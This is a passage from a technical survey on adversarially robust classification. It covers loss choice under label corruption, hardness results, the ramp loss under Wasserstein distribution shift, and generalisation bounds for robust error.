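Cross-entropy has a better bound when the data has a margin. Suppose the best classifier keeps every input, including the mislabelled ones, at least γ₀ from its boundary, and ε = (1 − ν)γ₀. The bound for plain adversarial training is then of order OPT/(νγ₀), again up to logarithms. The square root appears only when inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

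### Why corrupted labels cost more under an unbounded loss

The square root comes from a trade-off over the length of the weights. Take the best classifier, scale its weights to length ρ, and choose a distance γ. Its adversarial cross-entropy loss comes from three groups of inputs:

- a share OPT on which it is not robustly correct, with a loss of up to 0.69 + ρ each;
- a share of order ε + γ that it gets right but that lies near its boundary, with a loss of at most 0.69 each;
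- the remaining inputs, with a loss of at most about exp(−ργ) each.

For the remaining inputs to have a low loss, ρ must be about ln(1/OPT)/γ. But a longer weight vector also raises the loss on corrupted inputs, to a total of about OPT·ln(1/OPT)/γ. This roughly equals the loss from inputs near the boundary when γ = √OPT. At OPT = 1%, that means γ = 0.1 and ρ ≈ 46, and the corrupted inputs can add as much as 0.47 to the average loss, compared with at most 2·OPT = 0.02 under the sigmoidal loss.

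The slopes show the same pattern. The table gives the size of the slope for one example under each loss, with unit weights and ε = s = 0.1.

| Original margin | Worst-case margin | Cross-entropy | Sigmoidal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.1 | 0.957 | 0.000 |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.646 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.500 | 10.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.401 | 0.183 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.052 | 0.000 |

Under cross-entropy, an input's influence on the weights also grows with its distance from the origin, so an adversary does the most damage per flip by flipping the labels of distant inputs. The sigmoid loss saturates for distant inputs, so the inputs near the boundary determine the direction of the weights.

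*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) had already turned this into a lower bound for training without input perturbations. One set of label flips, applied to distant points outside one sector, makes the minimiser of every convex loss inaccurate. For Gaussian data, the minimiser's error is at least of order OPT·√ln(1/OPT), where OPT is now the lowest ordinary error. At OPT = 1%, the extra factor is 2.1. It rises to ln(1/OPT), or 4.6, if the data may have any log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), and is larger still for data with heavier tails.

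These factors are much smaller than the gap between √OPT and OPT. Whether cross-entropy reaches √OPT depends on the data. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) constructs a distribution in the plane on which the minimiser of the logistic loss has an ordinary error of at least √OPT/(60π). Thin strips of correctly labelled inputs beside the true boundary and two squares of mislabelled inputs both tilt the weights in the same direction. The lower bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%.

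The density in this example jumps at the edges of the strips. If the density changes gradually with direction, Ji and colleagues prove that minimizing the logistic loss gives error of order OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. For rougher densities, they recover the same rate with two convex stages, logistic regression and then a short run on a hinge-type loss, max(0, −margin), started from the logistic solution.

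### How each step turns the weights towards the best classifier

The proof for the sigmoidal loss tracks the distance between the current weights w and the best weights w*. The loss depends on the normalised score, so scaling w by a positive constant does not change the loss, and the gradient is perpendicular to w. A small enough gradient step therefore reduces the squared distance to w* whenever the gradient has a negative inner product with w*.

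For ℓ2 perturbations, we can see the sign of this product in the plane that contains w and w*. Each input has two coordinates in this plane, its score u = w·x and its position v along the direction perpendicular to w, on the side of w*. The example turns w towards w* if y·v is positive and away from it if y·v is negative. Suppose for now that every label agrees with w*. Then y·v is negative only at inputs where |u| > |v|·tan θ, where θ is the angle between w and w*. The slope of the loss shrinks like exp(−|u|/ε), so these inputs have little influence as long as θ is much larger than ε. Inputs near w's boundary dominate, and they turn w towards w*.

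Corrupted labels make some inputs pull w away from w*. Zou and colleagues bound this reversed pull by a multiple of √(c/ε), where c is the ordinary error of w*, while the correct pull stays above a constant. If c is a small enough fraction of ε, the correct pull is larger, and w keeps turning toward w* until the angle θ between them is of order ε. The two classifiers then disagree on a share of inputs of order ε, and another share of order ε lies within the adversary's reach. OPT is also at least of order ε, because some inputs always lie within the adversary's reach of the boundary of w*, so the robust error of w is of order OPT.

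Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that if the width s is very small, a few inputs close to the boundary may have nearly all the influence, and all of them may be corrupt. If s is very large, the final angle is too large. In their setting the right width is proportional to OPT, which is unknown in advance, so their algorithm searches over widths. With an adversary, ε is a natural width because the perturbations can already reduce the margin by that much.

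Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that at a suitable width, any weight vector with a small gradient is close to w* or to −w*. Saturation therefore does not trap the algorithm in their setting, and a user only has to compare the candidates. The result depends on having plenty of data near the boundary of every linear classifier.

### The conditions and what they exclude

The theorem for the sigmoidal loss requires the following:

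- The data have mean zero and the same variance, 1, in every direction. In any two-dimensional projection, the density never exceeds a constant (anti-concentration) and stays above another constant near the origin.
- ε is at most a constant for ℓ2 perturbations, and at most of order d^(−3/4) for ℓ∞.
- The ordinary error of w* is at most of order ε for ℓ2, and of order ε/d for ℓ∞.
- The weights have ℓq length 1 throughout training.

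Gaussian data meet the first condition, and so do suitably scaled data distributed uniformly over a convex body. Two well-separated clusters fail it because there is little data near the origin between them. The circle and the segments of the earlier section also fail it. Photographs probably do too, since neighbouring pixels are so similar that the variance is close to zero in many directions.

The theorem's limit on the ordinary error is stricter than the word "corrupted" suggests. For Gaussian data with ε = 0.0125, the adversary can push 1% of the inputs across the boundary of any linear classifier, so OPT is at least 1% even with no corrupted labels. The theorem allows corrupted labels to add only a small fraction of that. For ℓ∞ perturbations with d = 784, d^(−3/4) is 0.0067, and setting ε to that value makes ε/d about 9 in a million. The theorem gives no guarantee if 5% of the labels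 are corrupted and ε is tiny.

The proofs also have gaps. The proof for the sigmoidal loss assumes that the density in the plane of w and w* depends only on the distance from the origin, which does not follow from equal variances. The proof for cross-entropy requires inputs with ℓp norm at most 1, which for ℓ2 perturbations in high dimensions contradicts a constant spread in every direction. Both gaps look repairable for log-concave data, because the proofs without an adversary avoid these steps.

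### Why a symmetric loss works here

The sigmoidal loss is symmetric because its values at z and −z sum to 2, and symmetric losses fail the calibration test for linear classifiers. But adversarial training with normalised weights shifts the loss by ε, so it is no longer symmetric as a function of the original margin α. With s = ε, the sum of its values at α and −α is 3.26 at α = 0, 2.86 at the edge of the non-robust band (α = ε), 2.32 at 2ε and close to 2 beyond 5ε. Because this sum decreases as α grows, the shifted loss passes the test. Calibration alone does not guarantee a good classifier, and the theorem also depends on the conditions on the data.

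### Ordinary training reaches the same order

For data that meet the conditions of both papers, such as Gaussian data, the earlier result of Diakonikolas and colleagues is enough to obtain a robust error of order OPT without perturbing any training input. They train on the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(margin/s)) with weights of length 1, and their classifier's ordinary error is at most a constant times the lowest possible one, plus a tolerance t. The algorithm needs a number of examples of order d/t⁴, up to logarithms. For ℓ2 perturbations, three steps lead from there to the robust error:

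1. The lowest ordinary error is at most OPT, so the trained classifier's ordinary error is of order OPT, plus t.
2. Its robust error exceeds its ordinary error by at most the share of inputs within ε of its boundary, which is of order ε for every linear classifier on such data.
3. OPT is at least of order ε for the same reason.

This argument does not depend on how ε compares with the share of corrupted labels. It extends to ℓ∞ perturbations because the angle between the trained weights and w* is of order OPT. If both vectors have ℓ2 length 1, their ℓ1 lengths differ by at most √d times that angle, so the robust error is of order (1 + ε√d)·OPT, plus a term for the tolerance. For ε up to d^(−1/2), the dimension factor disappears. The theorem of Zou and colleagues therefore shows that adversarial training works on such data, but not that the adversarial step is necessary. On these data, all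 linear classifiers have about the same share of inputs within ε of their boundary in the ℓ2 norm, so none is much more robust than another with the same ordinary error.

Two 2026 papers continue the research on training without input perturbations. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* extends the constant-factor guarantee to boundaries that do not pass through the origin, for every log-concave distribution that does not lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* covers general linear classifiers and functions that combine several of them. "Robust" in that title refers to corrupted labels.

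### What is computationally hard

Without assumptions on the data, the problem is intractable. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) prove this for inputs whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1 and ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.5. Unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a linear classifier can guarantee a robust error within a constant factor of OPT.

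The task becomes easier if the output is judged at a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.9ε, while OPT still refers to ε. One algorithm for this easier task repeatedly picks a misclassified training example at random, guesses that its label is correct, and passes it to a simple learner that can make only a limited number of mistakes. If every guess in a run is right, the run ends with a good classifier, so the algorithm restarts until a run succeeds. For a robust error within 10% of OPT, the running time grows like 2^(O(1/ε²)) for ℓ2 perturbations and like d^(O(1/ε²)) for ℓ∞, times a polynomial, where d is the input dimension and 1/ε² is 100 at ε = 0.1. Under a standard conjecture about how hard it is to approximate satisfiability problems, the exponent for ℓ∞ is the best possible, up to a constant, when the reduction in radius is small.

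The difficulty comes from the adversary's freedom to choose which labels to corrupt. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) considers labels that instead flip at random, each with a fixed probability below one half. It shows that if some linear classifier is robustly correct on all the true labels, a polynomial-time algorithm can bring the robust error down to the flip probability plus any chosen tolerance, for any data distribution and any ℓp perturbation.

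Even under adversarial corruption, a learner can avoid a multiplicative increase in error if it has more computing time and the data satisfy certain assumptions. The method in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) learns a classifier whose ordinary error exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most order t, and only a share of inputs of order ε lies within ε of its boundary. The method needs d^(Õ(1/t²)) examples, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) extends this result to all classifiers with little Gaussian data near their boundaries, including intersections of linear classifiers and balls. When the benchmark is the best linear classifier, the learned classifier's robust error is at most the benchmark's ordinary error plus order ε.

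Their convex training objective is the average absolute error of a polynomial that takes distance as an extra input coordinate. A constraint on the polynomial's gradient bounds how much its value can change within that distance, and this bound serves as a certificate. The lower bound for convex losses does not apply because it concerns linear scores, and the polynomial is much more expressive. The drawback is the running time of d^(Õ(1/ε²)), again with an exponent of order 100 at ε = 0.1.

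## Shifted data distributions: the ramp loss as the exact worst-case error

When the adversary has one budget for the whole dataset instead of a fixed radius for each input, the ramp loss follows from the definition of the worst-case error. In the earlier settings, a bounded loss was chosen first and then evaluated as a surrogate for the robust error.

An adversary with budget κ can replace the data distribution with any other within Wasserstein distance κ. Turning one distribution into another means moving probability mass between inputs, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved. Inputs therefore move by at most κ on average, but a few may move far while the rest stay put. The adversary cannot change labels.

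### From the budget to the ramp

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) starts from a general duality theorem, but a short argument is enough for a finite dataset. Let point i have weight p_i, and let d_i be its distance to the nearest input that the classifier would get wrong if it had the same label, so d_i = 0 if the point is already misclassified. The adversary chooses the mass v_i to move from point i across the boundary.

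1. The adversary maximises the total Σ v_i, subject to 0 ≤ v_i ≤ p_i and Σ v_i·d_i ≤ κ.
2. The unspent budget κ − Σ v_i·d_i is never negative. For any ρ > 0, the total is therefore at most Σ v_i + (κ − Σ v_i·d_i)/ρ, which equals κ/ρ + Σ v_i(1 − d_i/ρ).
3. Each term of the last sum is at most p_i·max(0, 1 − d_i/ρ). Since d_i is never negative, this is p_i·φ_ρ(d_i), the ramp loss of the distance.
4. The best plan moves the nearest mass first until the budget runs out. Let ρ be the distance of the point where that happens. The adversary has then moved all the nearer mass and none of the farther mass, and has spent the whole budget, so both inequalities become equalities.

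The worst-case error is therefore exactly

the minimum over ρ > 0 of [ κ/ρ + the average of φ_ρ(d_i) ].

If the budget is large enough to move everything, the worst-case error is 1, and the formula approaches 1 as ρ grows. The width ρ is the distance up to which the adversary benefits from moving mass.

For example, take four points of weight 0.25 at distances 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, with κ = 0.25.

| Distance | Mass the adversary moves | Cost | φ_ρ at ρ = 1 |
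|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total or average | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The plan gives an error of 0.625, which equals the formula's value at ρ = 1 (0.25 + 0.375). Other widths give larger values, such as 0.75 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.6875 at ρ = 2.

### The objective for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the distance of a correctly classified point is its margin divided by the length of the weights. Giving the weights length 1/ρ turns φ_ρ of the distance into φ_1 of the margin, and κ/ρ into κ times that length. Ho-Nguyen and Wright therefore minimise

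κ‖w‖ + the average of φ_1(y(w·x + b)),

where b is an intercept. As before, ‖w‖ is the length that matches the norm of the adversary's distances. Engineers often add a penalty on the weights to prevent overfitting and tune its strength by trial. Here the strength of the penalty is the adversary's budget.

The minimum of this objective equals the lowest worst-case error, so the inconsistency of surrogates for linear classifiers does not arise here. By steps 2 and 3, the objective is also an upper bound on the worst-case error at any w and b, so its value is a valid guarantee even if training stops at a poor solution. Sorting the distances gives the exact worst-case error of that solution.

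Ho-Nguyen and Wright also describe the best classifier through the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. At level v, it is the average distance to misclassification over the fraction v of the data closest to being misclassified. The worst-case error is at most v exactly when v times this average is at least κ. In the example, the closest 62.5% of the mass has an average distance of 0.4, and 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. If the lowest achievable worst-case error is 10%, the best classifier keeps the closest 10% of the data as far from the boundary as possible on average.

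With a small budget κ, the adversary can move only part of the nearest point's weight across the boundary. The best classifier then makes the fewest errors on the data and, among such classifiers, has the largest distance γ between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified point. For n equally weighted points, this holds when κ is below γ/n, which is 0.0001 for 1,000 points and γ = 0.1. Minimising the robust error does not favour the largest margin. If the data are separable and ε is smaller than γ, any classifier that separates them with a margin greater than ε has zero robust error.

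### The hinge loss bounds something else

Replacing φ_1 with the hinge loss gives

κ‖w‖ + the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

which is convex. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) proves that, for scores without an intercept, this objective equals the highest average hinge loss that an adversary with budget κ can cause, provided that inputs can move anywhere and labels stay fixed. Moving an input by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖, so the budget adds at most κ‖w‖. To approach this limit, the adversary takes a tiny share s of the data and moves it a distance κ/s in the worst direction. As s shrinks, the hinge loss still rises by κ‖w‖, but the error rises by at most s.

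The hinge loss is never below the ramp loss, so the convex objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case error, but the bound can be useless. Suppose that the misclassified point in the example has margin −3 under unit weights. The convex objective is then 1.375, and no rescaling of the weights brings it below 1. The ramp objective is still 0.625, because the point is misclassified either way and a more negative margin does not help the adversary.

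The convex version is older than the ramp version. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary shift the training points by distances that add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the data, minimising the worst-case total hinge loss is the same as minimising the ordinary total hinge loss plus c‖w‖. Earlier robust formulations gave each point its own allowance, which Xu and colleagues considered too conservative because every point could take its worst shift at the same time.

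*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel, 2024) extends the convex approach to a multiclass hinge loss, and *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) extends it to higher-order versions of the hinge loss. Both still control a worst-case loss rather than the worst-case error.

### Can ordinary descent find the minimum?

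The ramp objective is not convex. Mixed-integer programming can solve it exactly, but Ho-Nguyen and Wright note that this approach scales poorly with the number of training points. They instead smooth the corners of the ramp, replace κ‖w‖ with a squared penalty that has matching local minima, and run standard descent methods.

Their first experiment used synthetic data whose label was the sign of the first coordinate. For each setting they generated 10 datasets and started the optimiser from 20 random points on each. They tried training set sizes that doubled from 100, and the table gives the smallest size at which, for every dataset, all 20 starts reached the same solution.

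| Data | 5 dimensions | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal spread in all directions | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Gaussian, unequal spread | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

The required size grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. Agreement between 20 starts is good evidence of a single minimum but does not prove it, and images have far more than 40 dimensions.

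Ho-Nguyen and Wright also proved a theorem for the limit of unlimited data. It makes four assumptions:

- the distribution of inputs looks the same in every direction around the origin, and has a density;
- the labels follow a linear classifier w* without any noise;
- the classifier has no intercept;
- the penalty is the squared ℓ2 length of w.

The only stationary point is then a positive multiple of w*, and it is the global minimum. Only inputs with margins between 0 and 1 contribute to the gradient. In the plane of w and w*, these inputs fill a strip beside the boundary of w, and the boundary of w* cuts the strip off at one end. Part of the strip is symmetric about w and can only change the length of w. The rest lies on the side of w*, so it always turns w towards w*.

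The penalty prevents saturation from doing lasting harm here. If w points exactly the wrong way, every input is misclassified and the ramp loss has zero gradient, but the penalty keeps shrinking w, and from w = 0 the objective decreases in the direction of w*. The theorem does not guarantee this for clustered data, noisy labels or images. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) warns that ramp and 0-1 losses can make support vector machine training prohibitively slow.

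A second experiment used corrupted training data in 10 dimensions, with 10,000 training points and 100,000 clean test points. Ho-Nguyen and Wright changed about 5%, 10% or 15% of the training points, all on the positive side, by flipping their labels to −1 and moving them farther from the true boundary. The hinge classifier's test error rose sharply as more points were changed, while the ramp classifier's was much more stable. The ramp classifier also had the same or a higher conditional value-at-risk at every level.

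This result comes more from saturation than from the duality. For the Gaussian data with equal spread, the penalty used corresponds to a budget of about 0.11. The changed points end up about 6 units past the boundary on average, so moving even 5% of the data back to the boundary would require a budget of about 0.3. The corruption is therefore well outside the set of shifts that the training objective covers.

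### What an average budget covers

An adversary that can shift inputs by κ on average can move every input by up to κ. The worst-case error under an average shift is therefore at least the robust error at radius κ, and the certificate also covers an attack with that radius. It doesn't cover attacks that can move every input farther than κ. In the four-point example, the certificate at κ = 0.25 is 62.5%. The robust error is 25% at ε = 0.25 but 75% at ε = 1, where the adversary can move three of the four points across the boundary with an average shift of 0.375. Unlike a per-input certificate, this one gives no radius for any particular input.

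The two criteria can favour different classifiers. On the two segments from the earlier section, the perfect line has a robust error of 0 at ε = 0.1, but a budget of κ = 0.1 can move 92% of the data across it. Among lines through the origin, the lowest worst-case error under this budget is 42%, reached when the weight vector is at about 63°. That line has a robust error of 5.7% at ε = 0.1.

The duality holds for any classifier, but the distances d_i are hard to compute for a neural network. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* estimates them with attacks that look for nearby misclassified inputs, then divides the budget among the inputs as in the derivation above. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the paper's attacks reached on one network per dataset. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

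| What the radius limits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.6% | 65.5% | 52.9% |
| Every input's shift | 55.5% | 27.7% | 25.3% |
| Root-mean-square shift | 25.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Average shift | 12.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As with any attack, these accuracies are upper estimates of the worst-case accuracy. The large drops from the second row to the last suggest that many images can be pushed across the boundary with much less than the full radius, which leaves perturbation budget for other images.

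The same paper proves that only the 0-1 loss, up to scaling and an offset for each label, always ranks classifiers by their worst-case error when the adversary maximises the loss directly. It also proves that for cross-entropy and the hinge loss, among others, a classifier with a worst-case error close to 1 can have a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with no errors. The ramp loss also meets the conditions of this theorem. The duality avoids the problem because it evaluates the ramp loss on the original data and adds κ/ρ, instead of evaluating it on the worst shifted data.

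Chen and Xie (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, let the adversary change labels too, at a fixed cost per unit of mass. The formula stays the same, except that distances are capped at the cost of a label change. With a cost of 0.5, the worst-case error in the four-point example rises from 62.5% to 75%. Once the budget reaches the cost of a label change, the worst-case error is 100% for every classifier. Chen and Xie do not restrict the form of the classifier. They choose a label for each training input with a mixed-integer program, or with a faster algorithm whose worst-case error is at most twice the optimum. Each new input then gets the label of its nearest training input.

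Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, certify neural networks by measuring the shift in the last layer before the scores. The classifier is linear there, so the worst-case 0-1 loss has a closed form. They wanted a worst-case figure because tests on a few new datasets were unreliable. For one training method, accuracy varied from 75% to 90% across datasets at the same distance from the training data. Their certificate bounds the 0-1 loss for shifts of a given size in that layer, but a small change to the pixels can cause a large shift there.

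## Error on unseen data: the ramp loss in generalisation bounds

A network can be robust on nearly all of its training images and still fail under attack on most new ones. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained VGG-19, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Under attack, its error was 0.02% on the training images and 58.92% on the test images. Longer training does not necessarily help. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes runs with robust overfitting, in which the training loss keeps falling while robustness on test data gets worse.

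A generalisation bound limits this gap using only the training data. Such bounds usually use the ramp loss, whatever loss the network was trained with. An engineer can train with cross-entropy, then compute the worst-case margins of the training inputs and apply φ_ρ to them. Saturation does no harm here because no training algorithm has to follow the ramp loss's gradient. The guarantee covers new data from the same population as the training data, but not the distribution shifts discussed in the previous section.

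### From training margins to the population

Write m for the worst-case margin of an input. For any width ρ > 0,

(1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0) ≤ φ_ρ(m) ≤ (1 if m ≤ ρ, otherwise 0).

The ramp loss of the worst-case margin is at least the robust 0-1 loss, so its population average is at least the robust error. It is also at most 1, and is 0 when the worst-case margin exceeds ρ, so its training average is at most the share of training inputs with a worst-case margin of ρ or less.

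A standard theorem connects the two averages, and Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply it to the adversarial case. Fix a set of classifiers and draw n training examples independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set satisfies

robust error ≤ average of φ_ρ(m) on the sample + 2C + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

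C is the Rademacher complexity of the set's ramp losses. Each training example is given a sign of +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, and each classifier's losses are multiplied by these signs and averaged. C is the expected value of the largest average in the set, so it measures how well the set can match random noise. If the set can produce any pattern of losses between 0 and 1, C is 1/2, the term 2C is 1, and the bound is vacuous because it permits an error of 100%.

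For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, so the difficulty in getting a small bound is almost entirely in C.

The proof needs the loss to be bounded and to have a limited slope. Because φ_ρ stays between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the average loss by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the largest gap between population and training averages, over the whole set, is close to its expected value. This step adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the bound. The expected gap is at most twice the expected complexity, and replacing that expectation with the value on the actual sample adds the same term twice more.

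The slope of φ_ρ is never steeper than 1/ρ, so by the contraction inequality, C is at most 1/ρ times the complexity of the worst-case margins. The 0-1 loss is also bounded, but this step fails for it because it has a jump.

The hinge loss has the opposite problem. Its slope is at most 1, but a single example with a very negative margin can move the average by any amount. If no margin is below −10, the hinge loss is at most 11, and the last term grows from 0.022 to 0.24. At the end of the calculation, the average hinge loss on the sample can still replace the average ramp loss, since φ_1 is never above the hinge loss, but this weakens the bound.

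### Linear classifiers and the number of pixels

For a linear classifier and ℓ∞ perturbations, the worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Yin and colleagues consider all w whose ℓp norm is at most W. If 1/p + 1/q = 1 and d is the number of input coordinates, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at most

the ordinary complexity + εW·d^(1/q)/√n.

They also prove that it is at least as large as the ordinary complexity and at least a constant fraction of the second term. The second term grows like √d under a limit on the ℓ2 norm but does not depend on d under a limit on the ℓ1 norm. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, independently found a similar upper bound.

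The extra term comes from differences in ‖w‖₁ across the set. The n random signs usually have a sum of size about √n. When most of the signs are negative, a classifier with a large ‖w‖₁ matches them better, because the adversary lowers all of that classifier's margins by a lot. If every classifier in the set had the same ‖w‖₁, the adversary would lower all margins equally and add nothing to the complexity.

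With d = 784, ε = 0.1, W = 1 and n = 50,000, the extra term is 0.0125 under the ℓ2 limit and 0.00045 under the ℓ1 limit. However, a weight vector with ℓ2 norm 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28. An ℓ1 limit that allows this vector needs W = 28, which brings the term back to 0.0125. An ℓ1 limit therefore helps only when a good classifier can rely on a few pixels.

Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST, training linear classifiers with cross-entropy on 1,000 images. A stronger penalty on the absolute weights reduced the gap between training and test error under attack. When they resized the images to 196 or 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's ℓ2 length fixed, the gap also grew with the number of pixels. The result at 3,136 pixels is weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing each pixel with four pixels of half the value is equivalent, for a linear classifier,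 to doubling ε on the original images.

### Choosing the width

A wider ramp lowers the complexity term, which is proportional to 1/ρ, but counts more correctly classified training inputs as partial errors. For example, if linear classifiers have weights of ℓ2 length at most 1, images have length at most 10, and d, ε and n are as above, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at most (10 + 2.8)/√50,000, or about 0.057. Suppose the trained classifier is robust on every training image, with worst-case margins spread evenly between 0 and 2.

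| Width ρ | Average ramp loss | Complexity term | Bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 114% | 119% |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 38% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 17.5% | 16% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% | 58% |

The best width here is about 0.7. Scaling up the weights does not improve the bound, because doubling them doubles both the margins and the complexity. Only the size of the margins relative to the weights matters. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes that when the training error is already zero, a richer set of networks can give a better bound if the margins grow enough to offset the added complexity.

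The theorem requires choosing the width before looking at the data. To pick the best of 100 widths afterwards, one can apply the theorem to each with δ/100, which raises the last term from 0.022 to 0.030.

### One hidden layer

For a network with a hidden layer, the worst-case margin has no simple formula. Yin and colleagues use a bound by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang (2018) on how much an ℓ∞ adversary can change the difference between two class scores. Computing the bound requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. The result is one number per network, which depends on the weights and ε but not on the input. Subtracting this number from the ordinary margin gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

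The loss applies φ_ρ to this lower bound. Since φ_ρ does not increase with the margin, the loss is at least the ramp loss at the true worst case, so the theorem still bounds the true robust error. If the absolute values of the first layer's weights sum to at most b₁ and b₂ bounds the second layer, the adversary adds 2εb₁b₂/(ρ√n) to the complexity term, an expression that does not include the number of pixels.

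The rest of the complexity term is too large for practical use. For 50,000 images of 784 pixels, all of the same length, the bound is above 100% for every network and every ramp width ρ. If ρ is no larger than the largest margin that the layers' norms allow, this term alone is above 40, or 4,000%. A wider ramp shrinks the term but raises the average ramp loss towards 1. By the same formula, getting the bound below 100% would take at least about 300 million images.

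### Deep networks

The usual proofs for deep networks work one layer at a time and treat each layer's inputs as fixed. This argument fails under adversarial attack, because the worst perturbation of an image depends on the weights of every layer. Xiao, Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two networks at the same perturbed input.

Suppose network A's worst-case loss on an image is at least network B's. At the perturbation that is worst for A, A's loss equals its worst-case loss and B's loss is at most B's worst-case loss, so the gap between the two worst-case losses is at most the gap between the two networks' losses at this one input. Networks with similar weights therefore have similar worst-case losses, so a finite grid of weights can approximate the whole set, and the size of the grid limits the complexity.

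For ℓ2 perturbations and images of length at most B, the resulting complexity is of order

(B + ε) · h · √(l·ln l) · (the product of the layers' norms) / (ρ√n),

where l is the number of layers, h is the largest number of units in a layer, and a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The paper also proves a lower bound on the complexity of the worst-case margins, and it lacks the factor h√(l·ln l).

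*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduced the dependence on h to a logarithm. Its bound has the same form as an early version of the one that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved for ordinary classification, except that the length of the longest perturbed image replaces B. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 8/255 can add at most 1.74 to an image's length, which is about 6% of the length of a mid-grey image (27.7).

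This makes the large robust gap harder to explain. The adversarially trained VGG-19 has a gap of 58.90 points under attack and 26.34 points on unaltered images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the adversary's larger factor in their bound, but most of that factor disappears in the 2024 bound. Smaller margins under attack could explain some of the remaining difference.

Their measurements of weights are more informative. Across VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial training consistently produced a larger ratio of weight norms to margin than ordinary training. For the margin they took the 5th percentile over the training images, so the average ramp loss at that width is at most about 5%. But they found the margins by attack, and a valid guarantee would need a verifier's lower bounds. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, reduced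 both the norms and the gap but made the training images harder to fit.

None of these bounds is tight enough to give a useful estimate of error on unseen data. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10 they exceed 10⁹, and because they shrink like 1/√n, getting them below 1 would take about 10¹⁸ times as many images. Researchers still use such bounds to guide training. *S2O* (2026), for example, bases a training method on a related bound that depends on the layers' norms.

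A held-out test set gives a much better guarantee than the ramp-loss generalisation bounds. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the robust error on the population is at most 1.5 percentage points above the share of test images without a certificate, for any network fixed before testing. This calculation has no complexity term and doesn't need the ramp loss.

### Bounds below 100%

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds on the robust error of neural networks, for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST (with a network of 4.8 million weights) and CIFAR-10 (41 million). Each network draws its weights at random from a learned distribution and classifies an image by a majority vote over noisy copies, a method that a later section explains. The vote provides a certified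 radius for each training image. The loss is 0 if the network classifies the image correctly with a certificate at the chosen radius, and 1 otherwise.

This proof doesn't need the ramp because it has no contraction step. It is a PAC-Bayes proof, which requires a bounded loss but doesn't limit the loss's slope. Instead of the product of layer norms, the bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution of weights has moved from a reference distribution. The penalty is small because this divergence is divided by the number of images used for the bound.

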